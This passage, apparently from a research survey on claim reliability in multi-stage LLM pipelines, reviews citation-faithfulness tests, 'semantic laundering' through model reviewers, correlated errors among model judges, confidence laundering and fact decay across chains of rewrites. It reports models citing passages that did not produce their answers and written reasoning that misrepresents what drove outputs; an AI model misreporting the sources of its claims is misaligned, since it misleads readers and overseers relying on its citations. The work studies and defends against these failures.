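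Khan and Bhuyan also caution that citing passage 4 might be a clumsy attempt to obey the prompt, which told the model to answer only from the passages. After planting, passage 4 did contain some of the answer's words. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many of the flagged cases fit this reading. Wallat and colleagues had tested a related possibility by giving Command R+ only the altered passage. The model reproduced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had passages it had originally cited. Most altered passages were therefore not enough to answer from, but the planted words sometimes worked as a hint.

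The probe can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that answers from memory and then picks the passage that best supports its answer would ignore the planted words and pass. The 14% is best read as a measure of how easily surface wording redirects a citation, and the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

### Changing a fact in the passages

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test more directly for reliance on memory. They take a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replace it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. The model used the passages if it reports the false value, and its memory if it repeats the original. For example, when they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct date, 1037, and cited two of the passages. When they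 changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, it answered 1967.

Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. This gives some reason to expect higher rates from models larger than those tested, though nobody has run this test on them. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages, so a reader can't tell the two kinds apart by looking for missing citations.

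Small details of the method greatly affect the measured rate. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not the titles, so a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" still contained the true date. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate for the same model was 4.6% when the false dates were only two to five years off, and 16.3% when they were more than a century off. A model that rejects an absurd date may have processed the passage and reasonably rejected it as implausible, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence. The largest Qwen model often gave the false date and added that the source seemed to be wrong.

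Abbas and colleagues also ran entailment models on these answers, and none could separate claims made from memory from claims based on the passages. They attribute this to post-rationalization, in which the model picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the claim passes a support check. This is a good explanation for ordinary use, where the passages are unedited, but it does not fit their own test, because they had removed the remembered value from every passage. The cited passages therefore did not support the claims made from memory, and a good support checker should have rejected those claims. The test instead shows that the entailment models failed to detect wrong dates.

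### Removing a passage

Context ablation is the most common test of use. The experimenter removes a document from the context and measures how much the output changes. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) poses the question as a counterfactual, asking how much less likely the exact same answer would be without the document. For a question $q$, a set of documents $C$, an answer $y$ and a document $d$, one can write this influence as

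$$I(d) = \log P(y \mid q, C) - \log P(y \mid q, C \setminus \{d\}).$$

A large positive value means that the answer depended on $d$. The test takes fairly little compute because, for each document, the model only calculates the probability of the original answer rather than writing a new one.

Redundancy is the main weakness of testing a passage by removing it. If two passages contain the same date, removing either one changes little, and both can look unused. A passage can also look unused if the model already knows the date, because the model can still give it from memory. Abbas and colleagues measured how well such methods tell whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. Their score is the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim based on the passages, so guessing scores 0.5. Removing one passage at a time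 scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite, a method that removes many random combinations of passages, scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on.

Comparing the model's predictions at exactly the disputed value, with all the passages and with none, worked better, averaging 0.79. But this mostly detects what the model knows rather than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values without any passages, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. Even with the best signal, more than half of the flagged claims would have been false alarms.

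Ablation also needs a control, because a model may write something different each time it runs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from a forecasting model's prompts and reran the original prompts to measure ordinary variation. Over 1,303 removals, changes in the forecast correlated only weakly with changes in the model's written reasoning (rank correlation 0.215, where 1 is perfect). The written reasoning was therefore a poor guide to which articles had moved the forecast.

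Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, combine ablation with two other layers of evidence. Their system scores whether the answer is correct, whether the cited documents are the ones that the benchmark lists as relevant, and whether removing each document changes the answer or its citations. Comparing citation with influence gives four verdicts:

| | Removal changes the output | Removal changes it little |
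|---|---|---|
| Cited | used | hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | uncited but influential | low influence |

A model with 3 billion parameters correctly answered 53.5% of 7,405 questions that require combining several documents, while its citations scored 71.6%. It often cited the right documents but still answered incorrectly. Faizan and Alharthi did not run the ablation on all the questions because of the cost. They report it for one question, which asks whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the right two documents. The ablation labelled one of them "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation". It also identified seven uncited documents as influential.

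This example is weaker than it looks. The influence scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.97 over the ten documents, so even the lowest must be at least about 0.65. Removing the supposedly unused document therefore still changed most of the output. When removing any of the documents changes the answer this much, it is hard to tell from the scores which ones mattered. Rerunning the model with a trivial change to the prompt would have shown how much of the change was due to instability alone.

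### Crediting the right tool

A citation may also name the wrong source when another source in the context supports the claim. Agents that combine several tools are especially prone to this error. ProvenanceGuard, Alvarez and colleagues' system from the earlier example of the patient's chart, checks for it in medical agents. The system keeps each tool's output separate, splits the answer into claims, and finds the tool output closest in meaning to each claim. An entailment model and several smaller checks then decide whether that output supports the claim. Finally, the system compares where the output came from with the source the answer names or implies, and blocks the answer if they don't match.

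In a test, ProvenanceGuard caught all 50 deliberate swaps between patient records and medical literature, but these were easy to spot because each involved two very different kinds of source. On ordinary answers with at most two candidate sources per claim, it identified the right source for 86% of claims. On a harder set with many similar candidates, such as the charts of different patients, the figure fell to 50%.

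ProvenanceGuard enforces correct citation more strictly, by not counting support from one source toward a claim attributed to another. However, it does not test whether the model used the cited source. A claim that the model remembered from training would pass if the cited source happened to support it.

### Whether readers need more than support

One can argue that this is good enough, because a reader who opens the cited passage and finds the claim there has a reason to believe it, however the model arrived at it. Scholars often remember a fact first and look up the reference afterwards, and nobody considers their footnotes dishonest. The rule on unsupported claims is consistent with this, since it requires only that the documents support a claim, regardless of how a stage came to write it. A passage that matches the model's memory is still evidence, and if the two are independent, their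 agreement is stronger evidence than either alone. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they object that a passage that did not produce the claim cannot confirm it.

Unfaithful citations hide how much the system relies on parametric knowledge. Readers who see a citation beside every claim conclude that the documents control the output, so they expect a correction in the documents to change the answer. If a hospital updates a dosage guideline, a model that has been answering from memory may go on giving the old dose and citing the guideline. The guideline would no longer support the claim, but readers could not have predicted this from the many correct citations before the update. A post-rationalizing model may also cite the one passage that agrees with its memory and omit three that disagree. Checking only the cited passage will not reveal the omission.

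Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should either leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. This would be more honest, but it assumes that the model can identify where its claims come from, and the evidence on how models choose citations gives little reason to think it can. Pipelines face the same problem between stages. The forecasting model's written reasoning was a poor guide to what had moved its forecasts, so the analysis written at one stage may not be what drives the next stage's conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, researchers worry that changes in training and further scaling could make such reasoning harder to monitor.

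To enforce the rule, a designer should check each claim against the source it names and treat the citation as a pointer to evidence, not as a record of how the model worked. If the documents are likely to change, the designer can also test whether the model is relying on memory by changing a figure in a source document by a plausible amount, rerunning the pipeline, and checking whether the new figure reaches the final report.

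## Whether passing through another model can justify a claim

Many pipelines include a stage that reviews another stage's work. For example, one model writes that a project is risky, a second replies that the analysis is correct, and the next stage receives the claim marked "validated". How much the mark supports the claim depends on what evidence the second model had.

### Warrant

Warrant is what justifies accepting a claim. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, define it for a claim $P$ as a pair,

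$$\text{warrant}(P) = \langle O, I \rangle,$$

where $O$ is the set of observations behind $P$ and $I$ is the set of inference rules that lead from them to $P$. A step in a pipeline adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new validated rule. A validated rule is one whose correctness somebody has established independently, such as a piece of mathematics or a verified algorithm.

In the pain trial, the analyst's 61% has warrant because it follows from the patient counts by division. The writer's sentence that the drug relieves pain in most patients does not validly follow from those counts. When a pipeline takes its source documents as given, they serve as the observations, and a claim has warrant roughly when the documents support it. If a system keeps its own record of how well justified each claim is, that record can be wrong, so a claim recorded as justified may lack support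 in the documents.

### Semantic laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar use the term "semantic laundering" for an error in how a system tracks the support for a claim. A weakly warranted claim passes through a boundary, such as a tool call, and the system treats the output as strongly warranted, even though nothing in between added an observation or a valid rule.

Their main example is an agent with a tool called "risk_expert", described as "Assesses task risk". The tool only sends the task description to another language model and asks it to assess the risk. If that model replies "High risk", the program running the agent files the reply as a tool result, just as it would file the result of a database query, and the agent bases its recommendation on that reply. But the second model had only the task description and its training to draw on, and nobody looked up a budget or a deadline.

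A reviewing agent can have the same effect. One agent recommends giving a task priority, another replies that the recommendation is justified, and the program adds this reply to the claim's evidence. In both cases the program judges a statement by the channel it came through. (The section on checks at each handoff describes reviewers that approved deliberately injected financial errors.)

### The self-licensing theorem

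According to Romanchuk and Bondar, better models cannot solve this problem. Their "theorem of inevitable self-licensing" states that circular justification is unavoidable in any system that meets three premises, which they think most current agent frameworks do:

1. The outputs of agents and tools share one type, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
2. The system accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
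3. The system gives each claim a status (assert it, assert it conditionally, or refuse), and statements written by models can influence that status.

In the proof, an agent writes a claim $p_1$ and sends it to a tool that contains a second model, which returns $p_2$. This output counts as an observation under the second premise, and it can affect the status of $p_1$ under the third. Since $p_1$ and $p_2$ are of the same type, statements of that type help determine their own status.

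The first premise is only partly true of real systems. Everything reaches the model as text, but frameworks usually tag it, and even the code in the risk-expert example gives the reply the role "tool". The tag shows which channel the text came through, but not whether a model wrote it. More importantly, sharing a type does not make a justification circular. Lemmas and theorems are all mathematical statements, and mathematicians use some to prove others. A justification is circular only if the claim is among its own grounds. The second model's reply depends on $p_1$, but a referee's report depends on the paper in the same way. The proof infers circularity from shared type by treating the two models as "the same epistemic process", which none of the premises establishes.

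The second premise comes close to assuming the conclusion. An observation is, by definition, something that can justify a claim, so a system that accepts a model's opinion as an observation has already allowed opinions to justify claims. Some systems do seem to work this way. In ReAct, a standard design in which an agent alternates between reasoning and using tools, each tool result comes back as an observation. But a model may still give little weight to a result identified as coming from a "risk expert". Romanchuk and Bondar did not measure this, since they present their theorem as a result about architecture that needs no experiment.

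The third premise covers influence that raises or lowers a claim's status, but only raising it is dangerous. A reviewer that can only lower a claim's status, for example by blocking it, cannot give it more standing than it had before. Laundering begins when the system counts passing the review as evidence for the claim.

The theorem is therefore a useful warning about systems that count model opinions as observations. "Inevitable" is too strong, because a designer can reject the second premise.

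### Observers, computations and generators

Romanchuk and Bondar propose doing exactly that, by having the programmer label each tool with one of three classes. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, reports the state of the world. A computation, such as sorting or filtering, transforms existing observations in a fixed way. A generator writes new statements, and every language model is a generator. Only results from observers and computations may count as observations, so the risk expert's "High risk" remains a hypothesis however capable the model is. (The section on labels that track where information came from covers integrity labels, a related idea with a longer history.)

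The scheme would fix the risk-expert example with little effort, but some tools are hard to classify. A web search returns text from web pages that a language model may have written. The search result is then an observation only that a page contains certain words.

Automatic checkers pose a bigger problem because an entailment model can be wrong, so it fits neither of the trusted classes. But if its verdicts count for nothing, a gate that uses them is pointless. The solution is to distinguish a claim's justification from evidence that the justification exists. The source sentence and the inference from it justify the claim, while the checker's verdict is fallible evidence that both exist. This distinction is clearest in the Lean proof mentioned earlier, which models generated and a computation verified.

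### When a second opinion is evidence

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that even an ideal model's output could never count as an observation. This is hard to accept. A thermometer reading justifies a belief about the temperature because thermometers have a record of accuracy, and a model can have one too. If a second model's errors are at least partly independent of the first's, its agreement is evidence for the claim.

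Suppose that half of a set of statements are true, and that each of two models misjudges 20% of them, whether true or false. The first model accepts a statement, so the odds that it is true are 4 to 1, or 80%. Then the second model accepts it too. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{P(\text{second accepts} \mid \text{true, first accepts})}{P(\text{second accepts} \mid \text{false, first accepts})}.$$

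If the errors are independent, the second fraction is also 0.8/0.2. The odds rise to 16 to 1, and the statement is 94% likely to be true. If the errors are fully correlated, the second model accepts whatever the first accepts, the fraction is 1, and the probability stays at 80%. In general, if the correlation between the errors is $r$, the fraction is

$$\frac{0.8 + 0.2r}{0.2 + 0.8r}.$$

One study measured $r = 0.39$. At that value, the fraction is about 1.7, the probability is 87%, and the second opinion is worth about half as much as an independent one.

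This counters the view that a second model can never add justification, but it does not satisfy the rule on unsupported claims. If the second model sees no documents, anything it adds comes from its parametric knowledge, and the source documents support the claim no better than before.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified pairs of texts as an entailment model does, which is the kind of judgement a gate has to make. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer for each of 1,000 items. Kohli converts the average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ between the errors of $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

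$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}.$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, since their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.44 for models from the same company. Asking the models to reason in writing first raised the average correlation to 0.46. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

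More capable models may not be more independent of each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. A model grading the others overrated weaker ones because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct. This matters for pipelines where a strong model reviews a cheaper one's work.

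Voting doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Correlation also depends on the task and on how researchers measure it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, report much lower figures for 38 models on ten benchmarks. On a scale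 where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.17 for pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for pairs with the least similar. But their chance baseline already accounts for wrong answers that attract most models, so these figures exclude many of the errors a reviewer and a writer are likely to share. The gap between 0.17 and 0.09 suggests choosing a reviewer whose writing is unlike the writer's, although Tieman and Markou did not test whether such pairs catch more errors.

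### New evidence works better than more opinions

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested how seeing the source affects reviewers. Three small models judged short factual claims from memory, including false ones made by changing a number or a name in a true claim. The models tended to miss the same errors, with correlations of 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. Among the false claims that GPT-4o could detect, the three models unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with a changed number and 3.1% of those with a changed name, about 3 and 18 times the rates that independent errors would produce. When the same models received a trusted source text with each claim, they did not unanimously accept any of these false claims.

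This test was easy because the source directly contradicted each altered detail. On 190 false scientific claims that nobody had written by editing the source, unanimous acceptances still fell from ten to zero. When a weak search engine supplied the evidence, the majority vote accepted about 2% of the false claims, down from 21%. But it also accepted only about 30% of the true claims, down from 60%, because the search often failed to find the evidence for them.

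Seeing a source can also distract a reviewer. On self-contradictory claims, the models' false acceptance rate by majority vote rose from 1.3% without a source to 13.8% with one. A claim can match its source in most respects and still make no sense. Zhou and Lin therefore show the source only for claims that the panel has already accepted without it, so the second review can only reject claims. This lowered the false acceptance rate on self-contradictory claims to 0.9%.

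*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) found that a panel of seven models became more accurate when a verification signal replaced one judge, although the number of effective votes did not measurably rise. All the gains came on close votes, the only ones a single ballot can change. A count of effective votes can therefore miss the benefit of one reviewer with better evidence.

### Testimony

Philosophers disagree about whether people can pass on knowledge they don't have. In *The Transmission of Knowledge*, Greco contrasts coming to know something "for oneself" with coming to know it "from someone else". The encyclopedia article *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains the transmission view, which holds that testimony can pass on knowledge but not create it. On this view, a hearer can learn something from a speaker's word only if the speaker already knows it. Romanchuk and Bondar's position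 is close to the transmission view.

Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample is a creationist who teaches evolution because her school requires it. She doesn't believe the theory, so she doesn't know it, but she has prepared her notes from reliable sources and her pupils seem to learn it from her. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, record the reply that the knowledge was already in the chain of sources and only skipped the teacher. The same reply works for pipelines, so nobody has to decide whether a language model knows or believes anything, as long as what it writes is faithful to its sources.

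Peter Graham devised a harder case to avoid that reply. On a field trip, a creationist teacher finds a fossil, works out from evolutionary theory that an extinct animal once lived there, and tells the class so without believing it. The pupils seem to learn something nobody knew before. But the teacher has made an observation and drawn a valid inference from it, which is what warrant requires. A reviewing model that rereads and approves a claim has made no new observation, and its approval may not contain an inference that anyone can check.

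Another group of philosophers, the reductionists, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. For a reviewing model, such reasons could come from its error rate on cases where the answer is known, and from how much its errors overlap with the writer's. A third model's opinion that the reviewer is trustworthy would be more testimony, and would need the same kind of support.

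The encyclopedia article also describes two detectives who each report that a theft had exactly one culprit. One has strong evidence that Steph did it alone, and the other has strong evidence that Seth did. A listener who hears only "there was one thief" seems justified in believing it, but the combined evidence doesn't support it. Two research agents can agree in the same misleading way if they report only their conclusions.

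### Confidence laundering

A handoff can also hide how unsure a stage was. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "confidence laundering" for cases where a shaky decision reaches the next stage in a tidy form and looks more reliable than it is. In their example, an agent chooses between three search queries. In one run it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. If it sends only the most probable query both times, the next stage receives the same text and cannot tell a firm choice from a near-tie.

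Shi and colleagues tested how much of this lost uncertainty a later stage could recover. They had Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, answer each question 20 times by writing a web search query and reading the results. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset that often requires combining several sources. They grouped the answers to each question by meaning and computed their entropy, which is low when most answers agree and high when they vary widely. They used the entropy to label each question as low or high uncertainty, then tested how well a separate predictor could recover the label from what the model passed on.

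The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen high-uncertainty question above a randomly chosen low-uncertainty one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| What the next stage receives | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
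| Answer and a verbal description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and data from the model's hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, carried the most information about uncertainty. But passing them on requires access to the model's internals and a receiving stage that can use them. A verbal description recovered much of the information that the bare answer lost, and any pipeline that passes text can include one.

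The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because about 79% of the 600 questions Shi and colleagues analysed counted as high uncertainty. If the test questions had a similar mix, always guessing "high" would have been as accurate as using the verbal description and more accurate than using the numerical score. The score's low accuracy also doesn't show that a single number carries too little information. The labels came from the entropy of the 20 answers, so passing on that entropy would have recovered them almost perfectly, though this requires running the model 20 times.

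The comparison covers one small model on one kind of task, and it measures whether a later stage can detect uncertainty, but not whether the final answers improve. Consistency is also a poor substitute for justification, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as having low uncertainty. Even a perfect record of that uncertainty would give the next stage no warning of the error.

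## How claims change over a chain of summaries and rewrites

A handoff can hide how certain a claim was. The next stage may also drop the claim, overstate it or replace it, and the stage after that will work from the result.

### Errors in a single summary

Older research on summarisation sorted unsupported content into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, as when a summary of a painkiller trial gives the number of patients as 15 instead of 51. Extrinsic hallucinations add something the source does not mention, such as the drug's price. Overgeneralisation and lost hedges are harder to see because every name and number can still be right. A summary overgeneralises when it applies a finding to people, places or periods the source did not cover, and it loses a hedge when "may reduce pain" becomes "reduces pain".

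Hallucination rates vary widely between models. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4.1 at 11.94% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.05%. FaithJudge is a language model that judges responses with human-annotated examples in its prompt. Each rate is the share of responses containing a hallucination, so the share of unsupported claims is lower.

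These models are well over a year old. Vectara, the company behind the test, has since introduced a harder one aimed at models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* describes a set of more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, with an update in May 2026. Rates from the two tests are not comparable, and both tests depend on automatic judges. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that such judges still struggle to identify hallucinations.

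Language models tend to overgeneralise when they summarise scientific papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on abstracts and full articles. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the study covered almost 5,000 summaries, and the share with inaccurate conclusions was 73% at the top of the range.

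Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human ones and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for broad generalisations. They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 35% of the models' summaries did, which is three and a half times as many. If 30% of human summaries did, the figure for the models would be 68%, which is a little over twice as many and still a large gap.

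Newer models (as of early 2025) tended to do worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable token. In an article for Stuff (2025), they add that Claude was the most accurate model they tested and prompts asking for accuracy can backfire.

One source of the problem is the generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Scientists often write this way, and models frequently do too. A generic omits who took part in the study, so a later stage of the pipeline may apply the claim to everyone.

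### The compounding baseline

If each stage independently keeps a claim intact with probability $p$, the claim survives $n$ stages with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.95$, that probability is 77% after five stages (as in the earlier example), 60% after ten, and less than 1% after a hundred.

This baseline assumes that all claims are equally fragile, and it is too pessimistic if they are not. Suppose half the claims in a text always survive and the other half have an even chance at each stage. The average $p$ is 0.75, so the baseline survival rate after five stages is $0.75^5$, or 24%, but just over half of the claims will survive. In general, the average of $p^n$ over the claims is at least as large as the average $p$ raised to the power $n$.

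The baseline also assumes that a lost claim never returns, and it counts dropping a claim and changing it as the same failure. The two are very different under the rule on unsupported claims, because a shorter text can still be fully supported. An omission does harm only if it makes something else misleading, as with Ann Lee's quarrel with the chairman.

### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news). They scored the resulting English text with FActScore, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check each small fact against the original. This tests the global rule directly, though omissions do not lower the score.

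One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, it was about a bus that had received a $50,000 fine. After 100 rounds, the number was still 50,000, but the story was now that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had hit it.

As bridge languages, French, German and Dutch did little damage, while Thai did the most. On the news texts, the average decline through Thai was roughly five times as steep as through French, for both models. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less text in some languages during training.

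The score fell most steeply when each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, with either model doing each translation. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, it was 0.054, which fits the baseline with $p$ at about 0.94. With the same $p$, the score would have been almost zero by round 100, but it was still 0.04. It had fallen almost as far as it could by round ten and then levelled off.

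Lowering the temperature and using stricter prompts both slowed the decay in tests with Llama on 30 news texts. At a temperature close to zero, the score dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at 1.0 it kept falling. This is probably because a model at near-zero temperature almost always picks the most probable token, so once a round returns its input unchanged, all later rounds will do the same. The strictest prompt forbade the model to add, omit or modify any detail. The benefit of stricter prompts seems to conflict with the finding that accuracy prompts can backfire, but a translator can keep every detail, unlike a summariser, who has to choose what to leave out.

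The effect also occurs without translation. When the models were told to rephrase English texts while preserving their full meaning, factual accuracy fell steadily and was still falling at round 100. The importance of this loss depends on how the text is used. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) put clinical notes through five rounds of rephrasing. The notes remained just as useful for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but became steadily worse for assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine detail.

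In the translation study, Mohamed and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work, so the results are a poor guide to how fast a current frontier model would lose facts.

### What survives a hundred retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous message and an instruction to share its "important parts" with the next agent. The starting text was an invented 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries. Of the 26 details they tracked, an average of 8.8 remained at the end.

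About two thirds of the details disappeared in the first 20 calls, which corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.95. Under the baseline, that rate would have left none of them in the final message, but the count settled near nine. Some details were much more likely to survive than others. The city's name survived every time, while percentages, quotations and hedges had half-lives of one to three calls. The text also shrank to about 50 words, which left little more to cut.

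Ghafouri and Ferrara warn of "certainty inflation", where a claim is repeated without its hedge. In the source article, a councilman argues that the budget is likely to increase, and a later message might state the increase as fact. Their counts do not establish how often this happened, because they tracked hedges and claims separately, and the claims disappeared as fast as the hedges.

Their next experiment gives better evidence. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, which scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point assertiveness scale. After 100 calls, all ten scored close to 4.4. The assertive versions became more cautious, which rarely breaks the rule, since a source that calls something certain also supports a milder statement. The tentative versions became firmer by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and nothing in the source supported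 the extra confidence.

Attributions were lost too. A balanced text on data privacy presented three viewpoints, each attributed to "some people". On average, fewer than one of the three survived, and the text came to describe a general framework for understanding the issue instead of views that people hold. Without a phrase like "some observers suggest", an opinion reads as a finding. Readers are unlikely to notice these changes. People who read the texts after 100 calls rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, though they remembered fewer facts.

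### Three agents that revise one answer

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors decreased along the chain. Chains of two or three models answered questions on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each later model read the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. A hallucination score from 0 to 1 combined a comparison with reference facts and a judging model's verdict. In three-model chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy should have risen, but it fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769.

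Jamshidi and colleagues classified how individual claims changed from one answer to the next. Corrections made up 35.2% of the changes, and another 19.4% weakened a false claim. Only 7.3% made a false claim worse. But 11.4% were deletions, and 3.8% were "overcorrections", which damaged a claim that had been right. Some of the improvement in hallucination scores came from writing less.

Some of the improvement also came from the choice of models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 seems always to have gone first and Llama-3-70B third, because Llama's average score matches the third agents' average to six decimal places. Jamshidi and colleagues also ran all six orders of the three models. Chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 alone scored 0.417, so revision still helped when it wrote the last answer, but by only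 a little over half as much as in the headline figures.

There were no source documents, so the score measures whether claims are true, not whether a source supports them. It improves even when a model adds a correct fact that it learned in training.

### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different processes:

| Experiment | What each call reads | Its task | Scored against | Result |
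|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues | latest version only | translate or rephrase | the original text | support falls |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | latest message only | pass on the important parts | details of the original article | 26 details fall to 8.8 |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | the question and all earlier answers | write an updated answer | reference facts | hallucination score and accuracy both fall |

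Other work from 2026 varies these factors separately. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, changed the task. Each call again read only the previous message, but was told to pass on everything. The messages contained 12 invented facts and went through six calls. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in each of the five message formats tested. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, between 61% and 82% survived. A capable model can therefore copy facts reliably down a chain. Zeng mentions another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and attributes such collapses to stages that must transform the content.

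The small model's results show that a single value of $p$ can be misleading. In plain prose, with an instruction to keep every fact exact, 96.2% of the facts survived the first call and 81.7% survived all six, close to the 79% that the baseline predicts. In JSON, a rigid format of named fields, only 80.0% survived the first call, but about 75% survived all six, far more than the 26% that the baseline predicts. The model lost most of the missing facts when it converted the text into fields, and very few when it copied those fields in later calls.

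Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced a person's name in the small model's third message, and the wrong name was still there three calls later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Correct names survived about as often. Where the wrong name survived, the later calls had copied their input correctly, but the final message did not match the original source.

Access to the original can undo such damage. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, built a four-call pipeline to solve arithmetic word problems and inserted a wrong step and a wrong answer after the first call. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 21% when each later call read only the previous output. It rose to 53% when the call right after the fault could also read the original problem, and to 60% when all three later calls could.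 Providing the outputs of all earlier stages did not make up for leaving out the problem, because those outputs included the fault.

Bu and colleagues also added a reviewer to the pipeline. When the reviewer could not see the original problem, it changed no answers on two of the four models tested. On the other two, it lowered the accuracy of a fault-free pipeline by 19 and 13 percentage points. A reviewer that could read the problem did 36 to 61 points better on the faulty pipelines than one that could not. The models were small and had their reasoning mode switched off, and the task was arithmetic, which a model can simply solve again. Recovering a claim from a long document also requires finding the right passage.

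### Summaries of summaries

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separates the harm of compressing a text once from the harm of doing so repeatedly. Eight agents took turns at a small text game with hidden rules, each playing one life and leaving a 300-character note for the next. In the ordinary chain, each agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own life. In a second chain with the same limit, each agent could also read the full record of every earlier life.

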